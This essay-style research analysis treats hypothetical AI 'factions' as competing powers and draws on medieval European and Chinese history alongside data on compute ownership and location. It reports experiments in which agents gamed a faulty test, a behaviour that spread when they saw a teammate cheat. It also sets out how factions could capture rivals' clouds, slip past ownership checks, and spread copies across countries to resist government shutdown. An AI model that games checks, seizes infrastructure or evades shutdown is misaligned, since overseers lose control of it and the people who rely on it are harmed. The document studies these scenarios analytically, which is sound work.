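Hidden tampering could reduce what the winner gains from captured machines. The loser might have altered them in ways that a search would miss, so the winner would have to inspect them, replace parts or keep them away from its important systems. But tampering would have to be very common to cancel the gain. A faction that captured 60 units and threw away a third of them would still gain 40.

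The winner might also want to keep some of the loser's AI systems because those systems could already run the captured machines. The Manchus kept Ming officials for a similar reason. Those officials could serve any dynasty, but an AI system trained to serve one faction might have no reason to serve another. It could also do poor work without the winner noticing. How serious this problem would be depends on how well the winner could check the system's work, and nobody knows that.

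An AI system that ran only copies of itself would avoid that problem, but the copies might not stay alike. Governors and frontier generals sometimes turned against the rulers who had appointed them. Copies of an AI system start with identical training but could come to behave differently as they work on different tasks and read different messages.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can happen quickly. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents could submit honest code or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. Only 7 percent of agents broke this rule when working alone, compared with 94 percent when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result.

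Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents among the 256 in each network. Over the next three rounds, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

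That last comparison doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause, since they changed only what the agents could see. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, so catching a violation did not stop others from repeating it.

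This means that identical copies in an AI faction can behave differently without any change in their training. But the agents only broke a rule to get their work accepted, and didn't turn against their owner or form a rival group. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the networks used only one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in the experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

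The change in behaviour did not last long either. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat at a rate of 70 percent within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. A faction could therefore correct much of this kind of divergence by restarting its copies, though the copies might lose what they had learned about the machines they ran.

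Other evidence shows agents splitting into groups. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how, in September 2026, a cheat spread among AI agents within half an hour, while about a quarter of them reported it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a different case, involving OpenAI agents, and cautions that it is still unclear how strongly cheating spreads, because agents that came across the others' suggestions may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

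Defence also trades off against unity. A faction that cut its network into isolated parts would be harder to attack, but the parts would share less information and have more chance to diverge. The faction would also find it harder to notice and correct a part that had begun to behave differently. Similarly, mountains in the simulation protect a state's border but also help its border cells secede.

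Captured machines would probably be easier to hold than captured kingdoms. Tampering and divided loyalties might slow the winning AI system down, but unlike a medieval king, it could erase and replace anything suspect.

### How long the barriers would last

The biggest difference between terrain and its digital substitutes is that mountains stay where they are. Between 1915 and 1917, Italy and Austria-Hungary fought 12 battles along the mountainous Isonzo valley. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite these battles as evidence of how hard such ground was to take, even for modern armies. Seas became easier to cross, but slowly. Ships large and sturdy enough to carry military power across rough oceans did not appear until the early fifteenth century, almost a thousand years after the western Roman Empire fell.

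In the simulation, terrain mattered because it stayed the same for 2,500 years. Each stalemate delayed a conqueror only a little, but the delays added up over hundreds of wars. A digital barrier might not last long enough for delays to add up this way. If it had a 2 percent chance each month of failing long enough for a rival to get through, it would have about a 9 percent chance of lasting ten years.

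A single failure could also do much more damage than in the simulation, where conquerors advance one cell at a time and an army that crosses one mountain pass still has to cross the next. Thousands of machines may run the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. Incompatible systems would limit the damage, so a faction has a reason to vary its software, even if that made its machines harder to manage.

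Defenders can also put up digital barriers quickly, which gives them an advantage over medieval European rulers, who could not create a mountain range to stop an invading army. A faction could disconnect a network within minutes of noticing an attack, and it could replace weak software with code it had proved safe.

The Alps were a natural barrier that protected small European states such as Switzerland as well as large ones. AI factions would have to build their own barriers with the same resources they used to attack. The strongest faction would therefore probably have the best defences and the best chance of getting through everyone else's. Such barriers might preserve a balance between rivals that were already about equal, but they would do much less to protect a faction that had fallen behind.

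## Concentrated computing and shared infrastructure

A strong AI faction would need a lot of *compute*, meaning the processors that AI systems run on and the power to run them. Compute corresponds to farmland in the comparison with Europe and China, because rivals would use it to fight each other and would also fight to control it. North China had one large core of farmland, while Europe had several. Compute can look like either, depending on whether one counts the chips by owner, location, user or maker.

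### One core or several

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 25 percent of the world total. It estimates that Microsoft owned the equivalent of about 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle 1 million. Together these five US companies owned over 70 percent of the world total, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

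If the world total was 20 million, the five companies' contribution to the unification index is

0.25² + 0.175² + 0.125² + 0.1125² + 0.05² ≈ 0.124

If none of the other owners is larger than Oracle, together they add at most 0.014 to the index, which puts it between 0.12 and 0.14. That is about what it would be if seven or eight companies owned equal shares of all the compute. Europe scored about 0.2 at the end of the baseline fractured-land simulation, so by this measure compute is even more divided than the simulated Europe.

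The result is very different when measured by location. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If no other country has more than China, the index is about 0.53 or 0.54. Concentration is increasing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the US share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

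Ownership and location differ partly because US companies build data centres abroad. Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Counting them would raise China's share from about 5 percent to about 8 percent.

Many of the companies that develop AI don't own the chips they use. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If none of the other four used more than OpenAI, and many small users shared the rest, the index calculated by user would be at most 0.07.

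As with the Holy Roman Empire, the index depends on what counts as one holder. If the US government could direct all the compute that American companies own, those companies would count as one holder with 71 to 95 percent of the world total, and the index would be between 0.51 and 0.91. If it couldn't, the index would stay near 0.13. Nobody has tested how far the companies would obey such a government order in a crisis.

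Compute also differs from farmland in how quickly it grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If total computing power grows at that rate, 60 percent of it is less than a year old and 84 percent is less than two years old. A company that got half of all new compute for two years would end up with at least 42 percent of the total, even if it started with nothing.

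According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. If each had a little over a quarter, the index by user would rise to at least 0.125. Compute would still be divided, but two developers would be far ahead of everyone else.

### Suppliers that rivals share

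These companies mostly depend on the same suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

| What is counted | Main figures | Unification index |
|---|---|---|
| Use, by developer | OpenAI 10–15%, top five under half | 0.07 at most |
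| Ownership, by company | Google 25%, top five 71% | 0.12–0.14 |
| Supply of chips, by company | Nvidia over 60% | At least 0.36 |
| Location, by country | US 72%, China 10% | 0.53–0.54 |
| Manufacture, by company | TSMC almost all | Close to 1 |

The concentration index is higher at earlier stages of the supply chain. Medieval Europe had no comparable concentration, since its rulers did not all depend on one supplier for goods such as horses.

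Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are another shared layer. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore supplies a competitor of its own lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI finds that DeepMind can't use a large part of Google's compute because other firms rent it or Google needs it elsewhere. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* that Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, even though SpaceX owns the developer xAI.

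Rivals that rent in the same building also depend on the same electricity supply and data cables. A power failure on one grid leaves data centres on other grids running. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, so cutting them could isolate a faction's machines on one continent from those on another without damaging any.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two ways a state can gain power by controlling such a hub. The state can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the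 European Union.

Farrell and Newman add that a state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using it. They wrote about states, so applying their argument to AI factions is an inference. A faction that gained control of a cloud company's management software might be able to watch or disconnect rivals without legal authority. Encryption would limit what the faction could see, but would not stop it from switching off rivals' machines.

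A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but customers can reduce the risk by renting from several companies. A faction that rented equally from three would lose a third of its compute if one cut it off. Chip manufacturing is a slower chokepoint but much harder to avoid. If a faction with 30 percent of the world's compute could get no new chips, it would still have all its old ones. But if the world's total kept growing 2.5 times a year, the faction's share would fall to 12 percent after one year and below 5 percent after two.

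### A border imposed by law

In November 2026 the US government used its position in the chip supply chain to try to block China's indirect access to American AI. It had already banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. This was generally legal, according to Epoch AI. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

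The new rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips.

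"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, compared with Google's 5 million. The operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work and data. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would mean that a law about customers had physically divided the machines.

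This border depends on a company's nationality instead of its location. A Chinese company's office in Singapore is on the Chinese side, while an American company's data centre next door is on the American side. Sellers and data centre operators therefore have to know who their customers are. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. An AI faction that rented machines through an ordinary-looking company might get past such checks, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

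Earlier controls leaked badly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records can differ for other reasons. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. Tavenner (2026) says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that US policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are after they are sold.

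Legal borders are also far easier to move than mountain ranges. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the system, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

Unlike the Alps, which obstructed armies from both sides, this rule keeps Chinese companies away from American chips without protecting China from anyone. It therefore strengthens the largest core in the short run, but it could also push China to build a separate supply chain, which would leave the world more divided later. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but China's separate core is very small for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028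 without foreign memory chips.

### When the weaker side gives up

The size of this gap matters because in Hoffman's tournament, with the prize and fixed cost used earlier, the weaker ruler withdraws once raising resources is about 3.5 times as hard as it is for the stronger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem much more evenly matched than that. Both rent computing power from large cloud companies and use chips made in the same factories. Their budgets may still diverge. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If two developers started with equal spending and grew at those rates, one would outspend the other by 3.5 to 1 after a little over four years.

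The gap between the United States and China is already wider. If their shares of compute (72 and 10 percent) fairly measure the resources each can raise, China's disadvantage in the model is about 7 to 1. A ruler in that position would fight only for a prize worth at least 67 times the fixed cost of fighting. China hasn't withdrawn, so either its leaders value the prize that highly or compute is a poor measure of their strength. Compute is probably a somewhat poor measure, because US export controls limit how much of it China can buy, whatever it is willing to spend.

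AI factions might have less reason to stay out of a war than kings did. In Hoffman's model, a ruler who stays out neither gains nor loses anything. An AI faction that stayed out might lose its machines to the winner. If it expected to lose at least as much as the fixed cost of fighting, it would fight however bad its odds were. A wide gap in strength would then lead to war instead of peace under the stronger side. This conclusion comes from changing one assumption in the model, and no real case tests it.

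### Whether shared dependence restrains rivals

Rivals that depend on the same data centre might avoid damaging it because both would suffer. Suppose faction A has 60 units of compute and faction B has 40, with some of each faction's units in a shared centre. The numbers are invented, and the chances come from the simulation's contest function on open ground.

| What happens to the shared centre | A has | B has | A's chance of winning |
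|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Destroyed, with 20 units of each | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Destroyed, with 20 of A's units and 5 of B's | 40 | 35 | 0.53 |
| Captured by A, with 20 units of each | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

Equal losses improve the larger faction's chance of winning, because they take away a smaller proportion of what it has. In the second row, the attack makes A more likely to win but leaves less to win, so the average number of units A can expect to end up with falls from 60 to 40. Shared dependence therefore deters A from attacking if it wants the machines, but not if it only wants to be the last faction left. In the third row, B gains from the attack because A depends on the centre much more than B does.

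The last row is a bigger problem for the argument. Shared dependence discourages rivals from destroying infrastructure, but it makes capturing it more attractive, because one operation gives the winner its rival's machines undamaged. Rivals might therefore avoid damaging a shared cloud while each tries to take control of it.

The owner of a shared cloud has the strongest position. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A cloud company that stopped serving them would therefore keep the machines. Competition among cloud companies is currently the main protection against this. That protection would disappear if one company bought out the others, or if a faction got into the management software of several at once.

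### Threats to data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the first state to develop superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop any state that tried. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to dominate.

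Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is trying to gain dominance.

If MAIM worked, it would make any attempt at hegemony provoke resistance from the rest, as alliances did in Europe. It would also avoid part of the problem Hui found in ancient China, where threatened states wanted others to do the fighting, because a single rival might be able to sabotage a data centre without allies.

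Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states couldn't see enough for deterrence to work. A state watching large data centres might miss an important advance in algorithms, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. For illustration, suppose a state gains 100 from success and loses 10 from a failed attempt. The attempt is worth making unless rivals would stop it at least 91 percent of the time. If the state would lose 50 instead, rivals would need to stop it only two times in three. Deterrence therefore requires either very good detection or severe punishment.

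In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAIM could encourage the strikes it is meant to prevent, because it relies on the threat to attack first, before a rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to hit back after an attack. This seems to me the more serious objection, because better detection would not remove it.

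The location of the chips also affects the balance. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival. Until November 2026, an attacker from China might have hesitated to hit a data centre in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies rented machines. If the remote-access rule drives those customers out, it will also remove that reason for restraint. This is an inference, and Chinese leaders may never have given that reason much weight.

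MAIM is a proposal about states, which have spies, missiles and territory. AI factions would probably lack most of these, so deterrence between them would depend heavily on which governments took their side.

### Governments as guardians and as a common threat

Governments control the land that data centres stand on, and they can send police to a site or order a power company to disconnect it. If two rival factions had machines in the same country, its government could use these powers to stop the stronger faction from taking over the weaker one's machines, much as governments in the fractured-land simulation settle disputes inside their borders. The government would have to notice the takeover in time. It would also have to be independent of both factions, which might be difficult if it relied on one for its defence.

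With 72 percent of compute in one country, a single government would have most of this power. It could preserve a balance between factions, or choose a winner. Forecasts don't suggest this will change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. That leaves 69 percent for the United States, which gives an index of about 0.5. Governments also have reasons to concentrate compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

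A faction that lost its machines in the United States might still survive on the remaining 28 percent in other countries. Its chances would depend on whether governments cooperated. Two hostile governments could each shelter a different faction, and the border between their countries would then keep the factions apart.

Governments might also push AI factions together, as Turchin thinks nomads did to farming states, if they became a common enemy by threatening to shut down every faction. Ko and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect the factions to combine. In it, threats from several sides favour several states only because armies lose strength with distance, but AI factions could coordinate over long distances with very little difficulty.

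But pooling resources might help factions less than it helped farmers, because a larger group of factions would be no better at stopping an engineer from cutting the power to a building. The group could still benefit from spreading across countries. If one faction had machines in two countries and another had machines in two more, each could keep copies of the other's systems, and four governments would have to act together to shut down either one.

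Governments could respond by dividing the factions, as Qin split Chu from its ally Qi by offering Chu territory. Because governments control the sites, they could promise one faction more machines in return for help against the others. A weak faction might accept, especially if it feared its rivals more than people. There is no direct evidence on how AI factions would choose. The history is only a limited guide, since the threat from nomads did not unite Qin, Zhao and Yan.
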